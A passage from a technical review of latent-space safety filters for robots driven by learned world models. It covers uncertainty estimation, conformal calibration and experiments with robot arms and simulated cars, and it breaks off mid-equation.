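The world model's transition model then predicts the next latent state from the current one and the arm's action. It was trained on 1,300 recorded trajectories, including 1,000 in which the arm moved at random, 150 in which it grasped without a spill, and 150 in which it grasped and spilled sweets. The last group gave the model examples of how a spill develops.

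A classifier gives each latent state $z$ a score $\ell(z)$, which is positive if the images show no spill and negative if they show one. The score replaces the distance to the failure set, which is easy to measure for a wall but not for a spill.

The classifier only detects spills that have already happened. To find the states that lead to one, the software computes the safety value function

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_u V\big(\hat f(z,u)\big)\Big\},$$

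where $\hat f$ is the transition model. As with the simulated car, the software learns $V$ and the fallback policy from imagined trajectories. It starts from a recorded image, tries out actions, and takes the results from the transition model instead of the robot.

Suppose the arm has gripped the bag near its bottom and started to lift. Nothing has fallen out, and the classifier's score is 0.9. If the score would fall to 0.5, then 0.1, then −0.4 even with the best possible actions, $V$ is −0.4. The model predicts that the arm can no longer avoid a spill, so the filter has to intervene before the arm reaches this state. During operation, the filter applies the usual switching rule, with a chosen threshold in place of zero.

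### Grasping the familiar bag

Nakamura and colleagues paired the filter with a weak task policy and ran 15 grasps per condition. The policy spilled sweets in 11 runs on its own and in 4 with the filter.

The researchers attribute much of the remaining failure rate to what the cameras cannot show. The images don't reveal where the sweets lie inside the bag, and the filter occasionally let one or two fall out. A more severe failure occurred when neither camera had the bag's open end in view. These runs used the familiar bag, so the failures occurred without a clear distribution shift.

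### New colours, a new tablecloth and a different sweet

All the training data came from one red bag of Skittles. To test the filter, the team changed the bag or the background and replayed arm motions they knew to be unsafe. The filter still prevented spills with Skittles bags of other colours and with a new tablecloth, but not with bags of M&Ms, which are stiffer and have a different weight.

On the project page of *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) use blocks whose colours were missing from the training data to explain why a new colour can be harmless. A green bag of Skittles, for example, moves like a red one. If the model's predictions stay accurate despite the change in colour, the filter can still rely on them.

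The M&Ms test is the first case so far to meet all four conditions for a documented failure: a filter was active on a real robot, its model came from recordings, the bag differed from the one in those recordings, and the robot spilled sweets. Tests with other Skittles bags show that an unfamiliar appearance alone does not defeat the filter. However, the M&Ms bags differed from the training bag in appearance, stiffness and weight, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. The filter also allowed spills in about a quarter of the grasps with the familiar bag, although under a different task policy, so one spill with a new bag would be weak evidence that the change of bag caused it.

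Nakamura and colleagues hypothesize that the encoder may give a bag of M&Ms a latent state similar to that of a bag of Skittles, while the transition model has no data on how the stiffer M&Ms bag moves. The filter would then wrongly predict that the M&Ms bag moves like the Skittles bag.

If the hypothesis is right and the latent states were identical throughout, the filter would have blocked the replayed motions at the same moment as with Skittles. The spills would then have happened either because that moment was too late for the new bag or because the fallback motion, learned for a softer bag, spilled the sweets itself. More recordings with M&Ms could help in both cases, because the model could use the print on the bag to tell the two products apart.

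Seo and colleagues warn more generally that such filters may miss new hazards and may also fail to prevent known ones. Spilling was a known hazard, with 150 examples in the data.

### Temperature and hidden contents

More recordings help less when two objects look the same but behave differently, such as a full and an empty opaque bottle. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested this on a real arm. They distinguish estimation gaps, where the observations don't show whether the system is failing now, from prediction gaps, where the observations show a failure once it happens but aren't enough to forecast it reliably.

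To test the estimation gap, Kim and colleagues had the arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate and keep the wax below 72 °C. The task policy left the pan there, so the filter had to lift it. They trained one filter on colour images and another on colour and infrared images, using 180 recorded lifts. The filter with infrared lifted the pan in all 20 trials, while the colour-only filter failed to lift it in 17 of 20.

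The colour-only filter did intervene, on average at an image brightness corresponding to about 69 °C, but its fallback policy then left the pan on the hotplate. In one recorded lift, the colour-only world model wrongly predicted that raising the pan would end in overheating. If the model predicts failure whether the arm lifts or waits, the fallback policy has little to gain by lifting.

A common accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. A simple classifier using the encoded colour images was right 87% of the time, mostly because the wax was safe in most images. With the safe and unsafe classes weighted equally, its accuracy was only 63%, against 50% for guessing. Kim and colleagues also estimated that a colour image removes 22% of the uncertainty about safety, while an infrared image removes 80%.

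The repair used the infrared camera only during training. The world model received colour images and was trained to predict the infrared ones as well. With this model, the filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. It still could not measure temperature, so it intervened at about 67 °C on average, with a standard deviation of 4 °C. The filter that had the infrared camera during operation intervened at about 71 °C, with a standard deviation of 1.5 °C.

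In one test of failure prediction, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The bottle was empty in half of the 650 training recordings. In 50 trials with a full bottle and no filter intervention, the camera-only model assigned a failure probability below 20% to over half of the motions that caused a spill. A model that also received data from a touch sensor on the gripper made this mistake once.

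The camera-only model was uncertain because it could not see the bottles' contents, but this does not explain why its spill estimates were so low. Half of the recorded bottles were full, so a well-calibrated model would estimate a spill probability of roughly 50% for a full pour.

Kim and colleagues then used conformal prediction to set a threshold for each model, aiming to let through about 12% of the motions that would spill rice. The camera-only filter blocked any motion with a predicted failure probability of 2% or more, while the filter with the touch sensor blocked motions at 24% or more. They ran each filter 50 times with a full bottle and 50 times with an empty one.

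| Filter's sensors | Full bottle: rice spilled | Empty bottle: harmless pour blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 14% | 82% |
| Camera and touch | 14% | 40% |

Calibration made the two filters equally safe with a full bottle, but the camera-only filter did so only by blocking most harmless pours. The calibration also assumes that new pours resemble the 50 used to set the threshold, which might not hold for a different bottle.

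A touch sensor alone would probably not have prevented the M&Ms spill. The rice recordings included both full and empty bottles, so the only missing information was which one the arm was holding. A sensor could have detected that the bag of M&Ms had a different weight, but the recordings contained no example of how a bag of that weight behaves.

### When the latent state hides a growing danger

A world model can predict every latent state correctly and still support an unsafe filter. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, prove this with a system that has only two quantities, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The encoder keeps $x_1$ and drops $x_2$. In one version of their example, the true distance to failure is

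$$\ell(x) = 1 - x_1 - 0.5\,x_2.$$

Let $x_1$ stay at 0 while $x_2$ grows in proportion to its own size, at a rate of 1 per second. If $x_2$ starts at exactly 0, it stays there and the system remains safe. If it starts at 0.1, it reaches 2 after three seconds and the system fails. The latent state stays at 0 throughout both runs, as the world model correctly predicts.

No check that uses only latent states and actions can distinguish these runs. The check that protected the Hummingbird drone from the fan compared measured motion with predicted motion, but a similar check on the latent state would find no error here, however long it ran.

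A hidden quantity is less dangerous if it stays within limits. In another version of the example, $x_2$ settles instead of growing and never exceeds 0.8. The filter gives a safety score of 0.5, but the true value can be up to 0.4 lower, so the engineer has to subtract 0.4 from the score. Mootz and colleagues call this amount the fibre defect, the most that true safety can fall below a reference value among states that share a latent state.

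A bag does not get heavier on its own, so a filter could in principle leave enough margin for the least safe bag that looks like the current one. To set this margin, engineers would need to know how much safety varies among bags that look alike, and they cannot learn this from camera images alone.

Mootz and colleagues tested whether prediction error is a useful warning sign by training 60 small encoders for a simulated cart that balances a pole on a 4 m track. For half of them, training also required that the cart's position be recoverable from the latent state. These encoders had a higher average prediction error (1.29 against 0.96), so an engineer who chose the encoder with the smallest error could easily pick one trained without this requirement. The estimated fibre defect separated the two groups clearly, with a median of 0.03 for encoders trained with the requirement and 0.80 for the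 others.

With the extra requirement, the estimated bound indicated safety in some region of the track for 29 of 30 encoders. It did so for none of the 30 encoders without the requirement. But 59 of the 60 kept the cart on the track in the tests, so the requirement affected what engineers could hope to guarantee and made little difference to how often the cart failed. The experiment had no safety filter, and the encoders received the cart's exact state instead of images.

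### A block that the encoder dropped

Information can also be lost between the image and the latent state. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026), a simulated ball rolls through a U-shaped maze containing a block, which is visible in the camera images and changes position between episodes. The filter checks each proposed set of five pushes and brakes the ball if it predicts a collision.

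The researchers built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position. In each pair, the same action was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. They compared filters that used three different latent states:

- the world model's own latent state, trained without safety labels;
- the latent state of a world model trained on safety labels as well;
- the latent state of a separate encoder trained only on safety labels.

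Each filter was calibrated to accept about 2% of all dangerous actions. The last column gives the share of reachable goals that the ball reached when a planner proposed the actions.

| Latent state used by the filter | Scene pairs told apart | Safe actions blocked | Dangerous actions near the block accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model's own | 0% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| World model with safety labels | 10% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
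| Separate safety encoder | 86% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

The first filter met its 2% target for accepting dangerous actions overall, but it accepted 15% of those that were dangerous only because of the block. The overall rate stayed low because most dangerous actions led into a wall, and the filter accepted few of these. An engineer who looked only at the overall rate would not notice that the filter ignored the block.

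The likely cause is that the world model is trained to predict its own next latent state, which it can do well while dropping details that matter for safety. Adding safety labels to that training changed little. The filter with a separate encoder worked much better, and the planner reached as many goals with it as without a filter. However, it allowed wall collisions in 6% of the episodes, compared with 1% or less for the other filters.

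Mootz and colleagues measured how cautious a latent state forces a filter to be by grouping similar latent states and actions into cells. A filter that makes one decision per cell has to block the safe actions in any cell that also contains dangerous ones. They call the share of safe actions in such cells the overlap. It was about 96% for the world model's own latent state and 45% for the separate encoder. The overlap depends on cell size, so it is useful for comparing latent states but does not predict what a trained filter will block.

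LatentSafe's encoder was a general vision model, so the maze result does not show that the encoder dropped anything from the images of the bag. A separate encoder can recover a block's position because the camera recorded it, but it cannot recover the weight of a closed bag from a single picture. The 2% target is also limited because Mootz and colleagues calibrated the filters on random actions. They leave extending the guarantee to actions proposed by a planner to future work.

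## A Jenga tower and the collapses missing from the training data

The recordings for the bag of sweets included 150 spills, so the world model had examples of the accident the filter was meant to prevent. Seo and colleagues built a safety filter called UNISafe for a robot arm that plays Jenga, a game in which players pull wooden blocks out of a tower and put them back on top without bringing it down. Their recordings contained 90 collapses, but the tower can fall in many more ways than anyone can record, and most of those ways were missing.

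### A car that jumps out of danger

The problem is easiest to see with a simulated car that crosses a flat area at 1 m/s. Every 0.05 seconds it turns left, turns right or goes straight, and it must stay out of a grey circle and a purple rectangle. Seo and colleagues trained a world model on the car's steering commands and images of the area. No drive in the training data entered the rectangle.

They then used the model to predict a drive into the rectangle. At the point where the car should have entered, the predicted car jumped to a safe place elsewhere. The simulated car moves 5 cm in one step, so no steering command could produce that jump. But the failure classifier scores only the predicted latent state, so it gives a car in a safe place a safe score, and a filter that relies on this prediction approves the action.

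World models often make familiar-looking predictions for unfamiliar inputs. If most of the recorded drives were safe, those predictions will probably show safe outcomes too, so the error is likely to make the filter too permissive.

### How the search for a fallback policy finds the model's errors

The filter's fallback policy comes from a search inside the same model. In each latent state $z$ it takes the action with the best predicted outcome,

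$$\pi^{\text{fb}}(z) = \arg\max_{a} V\big(\hat f(z,a)\big),$$

and this makes the problem worse, because an action can look best either by being safe or by being overrated.

Suppose the policy can choose among 100 actions with the same true safety value, and the model's estimate for each one contains an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. Each estimate is right on average, but the largest of the 100 errors averages about $2.5\,s$, so the model overrates the best-looking action by about that much. If the true value of every action is −0.1, failure is unavoidable. Yet with $s = 0.2$, the model estimates the best-looking action's value at about 0.4. An action picked at random would look safe 31% of the time, while the best-looking of the 100 would almost always look safe.

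The safety value function contains the same maximum over actions, so one overrated action also makes the state look safer. The calculation works backwards from failure and repeats the maximum at every step, which spreads the overestimate to earlier states that lead to this one. The value can never exceed the classifier's score for the current state, which limits the overestimate. But this score is high before an accident, so the limit has little effect.

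Real models differ from this example in two ways. Similar actions have similar errors, so 100 candidates amount to fewer than 100 independent chances of a large error. Errors also tend to be largest where the model has no data. If half the candidates are familiar actions with $s = 0.05$ and half are unfamiliar with $s = 0.5$, the winner will almost always be unfamiliar. The search therefore steers the robot away from its training data. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot would try the overrated action, get a bad result and lower its estimate. Here the robot practices only inside the model, so nothing corrects the error before the robot is in use.

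Seo and Bajcsy deliberately produced the effect in a later experiment, reported in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026). They used a simulated car whose steering reversed at random and trained an extra network to shift the world model's predictions, within a set limit, towards whatever made the car look safest. The resulting value function classified 32% of the unsafe states as safe. This share fell to 6% when they penalised shifts that led to latent states unlike the training data.

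### Measuring disagreement

UNISafe estimates how reliable each prediction is by using an ensemble of small networks alongside the world model, ten for the car and five for the robot arm. The networks all learn to predict the next latent state from the same recordings, but each starts from different random weights. Their predictions are similar where data are plentiful but can differ where data are missing, because training doesn't constrain them there.

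Each network predicts a bell curve, with a mean and a spread, rather than a single value. The spread represents noise that more data would not remove, such as the unknown position of a block that the camera cannot see. Epistemic uncertainty, which more data would reduce, appears as differences between the curves. Seo and colleagues separate the two with a measure called the Jensen-Rényi divergence,

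$$u = H\!\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat f^{\,k}\right) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H\big(\hat f^{\,k}\big),$$

where $\hat f^{\,k}$ is the bell curve from network $k$, $K$ is the number of networks and $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The formula takes the spread of all the predictions pooled together and subtracts the average spread of each one.

If the networks all predict the same wide curve, $u$ is zero, however noisy the outcome. If two networks predict that a block will end up at points 1 cm apart, each with a standard deviation of 1 cm, their curves overlap heavily and $u$ is 0.12. With standard deviations of 0.25 cm, the curves barely overlap and $u$ is 0.68, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two networks.

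The measure depends on the current state and the action, not on whether the predicted state looks familiar. This matters because the jumping car's predicted position was a familiar one. In another version of the car test, the training data consisted of 1,000 safe drives, with no examples of the hazard. The filter with the ensemble kept the car safe in 97% of runs, compared with 64% for a filter that judged only how common each predicted latent state was in the training data.

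UNISafe then adds uncertain transitions to the failure set. The score for a state becomes

$$\tilde\ell = \min\big\{\ell(z),\ \kappa\,(\epsilon - u)\big\},$$

where $\ell(z)$ is the classifier's score, $\epsilon$ is the largest acceptable uncertainty and $\kappa$ is a positive scaling constant. Take $\kappa = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$. An action with a predicted score of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 1.2 now gets −0.7, while a familiar action with a score of 0.3 and an uncertainty of 0.1 keeps its 0.3. The fallback policy would have chosen the first action before and now chooses the second.

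The software computes the safety value function from this new score, so the value is negative wherever the robot can no longer avoid either a known failure or an uncertain prediction. This is more useful than an alarm that triggers only after the robot enters unfamiliar states, because the fallback policy also learns to avoid them.

In a task where a car had to avoid a circular obstacle, the researchers combined 1,000 expert drives, which never came close enough to make a crash unavoidable, with 50 random drives. From 181 difficult starts, with the car pointing towards the obstacle, UNISafe kept it safe 82% of the time, compared with 63% for LatentSafe, a filter that ignores uncertainty. Over about 10,000 safe starts, most of them easier, the rates were 97% for UNISafe and 98% for LatentSafe. When the data was more varied, with 500 random drives instead of 50, both filters classified states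 equally well.

The car tests also exposed a weakness in treating everything unfamiliar as dangerous. Driving out of the image frame was safe, but the training data did not cover it. The researchers kept UNISafe from blocking this escape route by using the car's true position to switch off the uncertainty penalty there, which a robot with only cameras could not do.

### What the threshold guarantees

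Setting $\epsilon$ too low makes the filter block familiar actions, and setting it too high lets unfamiliar ones through. Seo and colleagues set it by conformal prediction on held-out trajectories, of which they had 30 for the Jenga arm. For each trajectory, they found the uncertainty level that 10% of its steps exceeded, and they used the 28th smallest of these 30 levels as $\epsilon$.

The guarantee is that a new trajectory of the same kind has at least a 90% chance of having no more than 10% of its steps above the threshold. The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets. With only 30 trajectories, the true probability for a particular threshold typically differs from it by about five percentage points. A stricter rule that allowed no steps above the threshold would have put $\epsilon$ at the highest noisy peaks, and the filter would have missed more unfamiliar steps.

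The guarantee limits false alarms on familiar data but not missed alarms, because calibrating for missed alarms would require examples of unfamiliar transitions, which the data by definition lack. In the car test with the missing hazard, the calibrated filter recognised 95% of the unsafe states. When the researchers raised the threshold by 0.3, it recognised only 43%, though the false-alarm guarantee would still have held. The networks can also all make the same wrong prediction. *When World Models Lie* (2026) addresses this case by comparing predictions with later camera images.

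Calibrating on dangerous actions gives the opposite guarantee, a limit on how often the filter accepts a dangerous action. Mootz and colleagues calibrated their filters this way in the maze with the movable block. Their theorem needs at least $1/\delta - 1$ recorded dangerous actions to guarantee a miss rate of at most $\delta$, or 49 for a rate of 2%. As with the pours of rice, the limit holds only if new cases resemble the calibration data, so it does not cover a kind of collapse that nobody has recorded.

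Even the limit on false alarms can fail to hold in deployment, because it assumes that new trajectories come from the same distribution as the training data. Both a new task policy and the filter's own interventions change which trajectories occur. Seo and colleagues say their guarantee covers only the detector of unfamiliar transitions. The value function and the fallback policy are trained by reinforcement learning, and no bound covers their errors.

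### Pulling a block from a simulated stack

In the first test with a robot arm, run in a simulator, the arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block came to rest on the bottom one. The world model learned from 3,000 trajectories of the task policy, some safe and some not. Seo and colleagues then ran the policy from 1,000 random starting positions with each filter. In an appendix, they repeated the test with a diffusion policy, a neural network trained to imitate 200 safe demonstrations.

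| Task policy | Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Steps with an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning | LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Reinforcement learning | UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Diffusion | None | 52% | 44% | 4% | 0% |
| Diffusion | LatentSafe | 42% | 51% | 7% | 9% |
| Diffusion | UNISafe | 57% | 15% | 28% | 38% |

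With the original task policy, UNISafe halved the failures, but it intervened in more than a third of the steps and left more runs unfinished. With the diffusion policy, it prevented more failures, but most of those runs went unfinished instead of succeeding.

The most striking result is that LatentSafe raised the failure rate from 44% to 51%. If that test also used 1,000 starts, the difference is about three standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it. In a harder version, with blocks of varying size, weight and friction, LatentSafe again raised the diffusion policy's failure rate, from 58% to 62%. A filter can raise the failure rate only by replacing actions that would have succeeded with worse ones, not merely by missing dangers. A fallback policy that prefers overrated actions does this. In one recorded run, LatentSafe intervened late and then made an abrupt movement that caused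 the failure.

The diffusion policy probably also took the arm further from the training data. The world model had learned from the other policy's trajectories, and its average training loss on the diffusion policy's unfiltered runs was about 50% higher. The engineers caused this shift by changing the task policy, which a safety filter is supposed to allow. Because the blocks were simulated, the case does not meet the strict definition of a documented failure.

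The choice of uncertainty measure mainly affected how often the filter intervened and how many runs finished. A version of UNISafe that did not separate noise from lack of data had a slightly lower failure rate with the original task policy (18%), but it intervened in 51% of steps and left 28% of runs unfinished.

Seo and colleagues also trained a task policy inside the world model without a safety filter, subtracting a penalty for uncertain predictions from its reward. This policy failed in 63% of runs on the standard task and 95% on the harder one. Adding UNISafe reduced the rates to 26% and 36%. A large enough predicted reward can outweigh a penalty, whereas the filter treats the threshold as a limit.

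### The Jenga tower

For the real tower, Seo and colleagues recorded 720 trajectories with a robot arm and two cameras. The task was to take out a target block and place it on top. The arm completed the task in 480 trajectories, the tower fell in 90, and in the other 150 the arm moved at random without touching the blocks. The blocks stood in the same arrangement throughout, apart from small differences in position.

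A person first controlled the arm while the filter checked each command. With UNISafe, the operator could tilt and pull the block as the task requires, and the filter intervened when the movements became erratic. With LatentSafe, the filter let risky movements through and the tower fell. The paper gives no figures for this test, so it is unclear how often UNISafe interfered with a careful operator.

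The researchers then replayed 50 recorded motions that had brought the tower down. The tower fell in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and 82% with LatentSafe. UNISafe intervened when the predicted value fell to 0.05. LatentSafe had a higher threshold of 0.2 because its values were inflated and it would otherwise have intervened even less. This favoured LatentSafe, but it still intervened in only 8% of the steps, compared with 19% for UNISafe.

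LatentSafe's 41 collapses nearly meet the strict definition of a documented failure, because a filter with a model learned from recordings was active on a real robot when the tower fell. It is uncertain whether the arm had left the training data, and the paper does not describe how the replayed motions differ from the 90 recorded collapses. The main evidence that it had is the comparison with a filter that also avoided unfamiliar transitions, which prevented most of the collapses. A lack of caution alone explains the collapses less well, because the larger margin had not solved the problem. According to the researchers, LatentSafe kept choosing uncertain actions whose values it overestimated.

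Every motion in the replays was harmful, so they cannot measure conservatism. In the simulated stack, where runs could also succeed, UNISafe left 8% to 33% of runs unfinished, depending on the task policy and task version.

UNISafe can also stop the robot altogether. If even the fallback policy's next action has uncertainty above the threshold, the arm halts and waits for a person, on the assumption that the filter can no longer help. In demonstrations, a new block colour did not trigger a halt, but images that differed greatly from the training data did. Halting suits a robot arm at a table, but a drone or a car at speed would need some other last resort.

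### Other ways to stay near the data

The idea of keeping a robot close to its training data predates UNISafe. Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022) proposed Lyapunov density models, which estimate how well the data cover each state and action, and whether the system can stay in well-covered regions after taking that action. This resembles a safety value function in which poor coverage takes the place of a collision. Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea to control barrier functions. Their in-distribution barrier functions are learned from safe demonstrations, without examples of failure.

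Seo and colleagues argue that such methods either count only safe trajectories as familiar or lack a calibrated threshold. They did not run the original methods on the block task, but they tested two filters based on similar ideas. One learned only from 1,500 successful trajectories, treated everything else as unfamiliar, and failed in 28% of runs. The other estimated how common each combination of latent state and action was, and failed in 24%. UNISafe failed in 20%, a modest improvement, but the first filter left only 1% of runs unfinished. A filter that learns only from successes also cannot distinguish a new but harmless action from a dangerous one.

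A robot confined to familiar states cannot collect the data that would make other states familiar. The Hummingbird drone had this problem when its contracted safe set kept it out of the wind. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) describes Dyna-SAuR, a method that widens the familiar region in rounds. It trains an ensemble of dynamics models, then a filter that avoids both failures and uncertain predictions, and then a task policy that explores with this filter in place. The new data make the models more certain, so the next filter can allow more. The filter replaces a forbidden action with the nearest allowed one instead of switching to a fallback policy.

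In simulation, a cart balancing a pole reached a goal far from the initial data with at most one failure during training. On this task and on a simulated two-legged walker, Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures than the methods it was compared with. On the walker, which has 17 state variables, the region of certainty grew much less and the policy stopped improving. Eisele and colleagues list expansion in such large state spaces as a limitation. They report no tests on a real robot, which would also need initial data from a safe source.

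UNISafe has a different weakness, because it scores a familiar action by its average predicted outcome. If an egg usually slides off a spatula onto the plate but sometimes flips over, the average can look safe. Seo and Bajcsy therefore trained a filter against the worst outcome that is plausible under the world model. In their simulation, an arm had to slide one block onto another while the blocks' weight and friction varied and could not be observed. With one task policy, 54% of runs failed without a filter, 54% with a filter that used average outcomes, and 19% with the worst-case filter.

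Here too, the search exploited the model's errors, this time in the pessimistic direction. When the researchers removed the check that kept predictions close to the training data, the simulated opponent found impossible ways for the block to fall. The resulting filter was so cautious that no run succeeded, and 43% of runs still ended in failure. A network that searches for the best or worst outcome needs a limit on how far it can stray from the training data. Seo and Bajcsy set that limit using familiar trajectories, as UNISafe does. On a real arm that served fried eggs, their filter reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%. The egg's friction varied with the tape on the spatula, which the robot could not sense.

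## Prediction errors that the uncertainty estimate did not notice

UNISafe treats a prediction as dangerous when its networks disagree about it. This protects the robot only if the networks disagree wherever the world model is wrong. *When World Models Lie*, by John Cao and Somil Bansal, describes a simulation in which the networks agreed on a wrong prediction until a car hit an obstacle.

### A patch where the car speeds up

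Cao and Bansal trained a world model on images of the driving area from 1,500 drives at normal speed. They then added a round "slippery" patch in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast.

A car that steers at a fixed maximum rate has a turning radius equal to its speed divided by that rate, so it must start turning earlier when it drives faster. At 1 m/s and 1.25 radians per second the radius is 0.8 m, so a car heading straight for a wall can still turn away when it is 0.8 m from it. At 1.5 m/s the radius is 1.2 m, and a filter that learned the car's behavior at 1 m/s starts the turn 0.4 m too late.

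Cao and Bansal drove the car into the patch with three filters, LatentSafe, UNISafe and ACoFi, and it collided under all three. ACoFi, from Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai's *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026), raises its safety threshold when its recent safety estimates have turned out too high. Cao and Bansal give no collision rate for this test, so it shows how such a failure happens but not how often.

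### Why the networks kept agreeing

UNISafe's disagreement score stayed below its threshold from the moment the car entered the patch until the collision. Cao and Bansal also mapped the score over positions and headings, and found no noticeable difference between the inside and outside of the patch.

After training, each network in the ensemble is a fixed function of the latent state $z$ and the action $a$, so their disagreement $u(z,a)$ is too. If the car enters the patch with the same $z$ and $a$ as before, every network makes the same prediction and $u$ does not change. This holds even if one step now carries the car 7.5 cm instead of 5 cm, because the distance the car actually travels is not an input to $u$.

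The model already had plenty of data on these states and actions. More recordings at the old speed would only make the networks agree more closely, and a larger ensemble would not help. Lowering the threshold would not help either, because a threshold low enough to flag the patch would also flag the same states on normal ground.

The argument is exact only when the input is the same. The recurrent world model in this test combines each new image with its memory of earlier ones, so a car that moves too fast could produce an unfamiliar latent state and raise the disagreement. That did not happen here, probably because a car 2.5 cm further along looks like any other car in the recordings.

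### Disagreement that fades while the error grows

The networks can also agree on wrong predictions during the imagined runs from which a filter learns its value function. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Biased Dreams*, using the same kind of recurrent world model and an ensemble of five networks. They tested four simulated tasks, such as swinging up a pole on a cart and making a two-legged figure run. For each trained model, they picked the ten starting states with the lowest disagreement and the ten with the highest, and had the model predict 50 steps from each. They then carried out the same actions in the simulator and compared the resulting body positions with the predicted ones.

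The imagined positions drifted away from the simulated ones from both familiar and unfamiliar starts. From the familiar starts, the disagreement stayed low throughout. From the unfamiliar starts, it began high but soon fell to the same level, even though the predictions were still getting worse. Berger and colleagues think that the model pulls imagined runs towards well-recorded regions, as with the car that jumped to a safe place in the tests of UNISafe. When an ensemble predicted joint positions and speeds directly, without a latent state, its predictions became unstable, but its disagreement rose along with the error.

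The paper describes its evidence for this pull as qualitative. It also used the five networks' disagreement to sort the starting states, so a state on which all five made the same error would have counted as familiar.

UNISafe's value function keeps the lowest score along an imagined run, so a single step with high disagreement marks the run as unsafe even if all later steps look familiar. This reduces the finding's effect on UNISafe, but the risk remains for runs where each step is slightly wrong and no step crosses the disagreement threshold.

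*The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* describes a case in which ensemble disagreement carried almost no information about obstacles. A world model for a car in the CARLA driving simulator lost track of obstacles when predicting the drive ahead. The car avoided none of them unless the planner received their true coordinates. When cases with and without an obstacle were compared, disagreement was higher for the case with the obstacle 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

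### A score that compares the filter with itself

ACoFi does not use an ensemble. Before each action, a network estimates the safety value $Q(z_t,a_t)$ that will follow from it. After the action, the software encodes the new image and computes

$$R_t = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z_t) + \gamma\,\min\{\ell(z_t),\,V(z_{t+1})\},$$

where $\ell$ is the classifier's score and $\gamma$ is a constant below 1. With $\gamma$ close to 1, $R_t$ is roughly the value of the state the car actually reached. The score $\max\{Q - R_t, 0\}$ records how much too optimistic the earlier estimate was, and the filter turns recent scores into an extra margin that the next action must clear.

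On the slippery patch this score stayed at zero for several steps, so the filter added no margin. Suppose the network estimated a value of 0.80 before a step, and the car then ended up 2.5 cm further along than predicted, where the same network estimates 0.82. The score is zero and the drive appears to be getting safer. But the network learned both values in a world model that covers only the normal speed, and at the new speed the true value may already be negative. Cao and Bansal conclude that the score measures whether the value function is self-consistent.

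The tests by Huriot and colleagues were unlikely to expose this failure. In one, a simulated car's speed changed at random at every step, between zero and twice the normal speed. The car spent on average 2.0 of about 605 steps below the safety threshold with ACoFi, against 3.8 of about 608 with a fixed threshold. In a harder driving simulation, it spent between 20 and 54 of 1,000 steps below the safety threshold with ACoFi, depending on the setting, against 140 with the fixed threshold. The tests counted a step as unsafe when the *learned* value was too low, so the measure of success has the same weakness as the filter. The random speeds also averaged out to the normal speed, whereas the patch pushes every step in the same direction.

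Huriot and colleagues' guarantee, which they call soft, limits how often the learned value falls below its predicted bound. To draw a conclusion about real safety, they assume that errors in the learned value correspond to changes in true safety, but this assumption did not hold on the patch.

### Using the error itself

Cao and Bansal's remedy is to measure the prediction error directly, much as the online check on the Hummingbird drone compared measured and predicted motion. At each step, the software computes

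$$e_t = \lVert z_t - \hat z_t \rVert,$$

the distance between the latent state $\hat z_t$ that the world model predicted and the latent state $z_t$ that the encoder infers from the new image. When the car entered the patch, $e_t$ rose sharply.

The filter then needs a radius $q_t$ that the next error will probably not exceed. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, adjusts the radius as errors come in, so new errors need not resemble the old ones. The radius is the level that a share $\alpha_t$ of the recorded errors exceed, and after each step the software updates that share:

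$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda\,(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t),$$

where $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. The engineer chooses the target rate $\alpha$ and the step size $\lambda$.

Cao and Bansal used $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$. Each miss (an error outside the radius) lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04, and each error inside raises it by 0.01, so the two balance when one error in five is a miss. After one miss, $\alpha_t$ drops from 0.20 to 0.16, and the radius grows to the level that only 16% of the recorded errors exceed. Five misses in a row from 0.20 bring $\alpha_t$ to zero, which takes a third of a second on a robot that runs at 15 steps a second. The radius would then be infinite, so a fixed cap, $q_{\max}$, replaces it.

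The filter judges the proposed action by the worst latent state within the radius:

$$\bar V(\hat z_{t+1}) = \min\big\{V(z) : \lVert z - \hat z_{t+1}\rVert \le \min(q_{t+1},\, q_{\max})\big\}.$$

Suppose the predicted state has a value of 0.5, and the value falls by 0.2 per unit of distance in the steepest direction. The worst value is 0.4 within a radius of 0.5 and 0.1 within a radius of 2. If the threshold is 0.15, the filter allows the action with the smaller radius and intervenes with the larger one. On the slippery patch, the larger radius triggered the fallback policy early enough to steer the car past the obstacle.

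The radius is capped because a wide search can find latent states that match no real situation. The software sets the cap by conformal prediction on held-out runs, as UNISafe does for its threshold. At the start of a run, before any errors have been recorded, the radius equals the cap.

### What the guarantee covers

Cao and Bansal prove that, with probability at least $1-\alpha_{\text{cal}}$, the share of steps in which the error exceeds the radius is at most

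$$\alpha + \alpha_{\text{traj}} + \frac{\max(\alpha,\,1-\alpha) + \lambda}{T\lambda},$$

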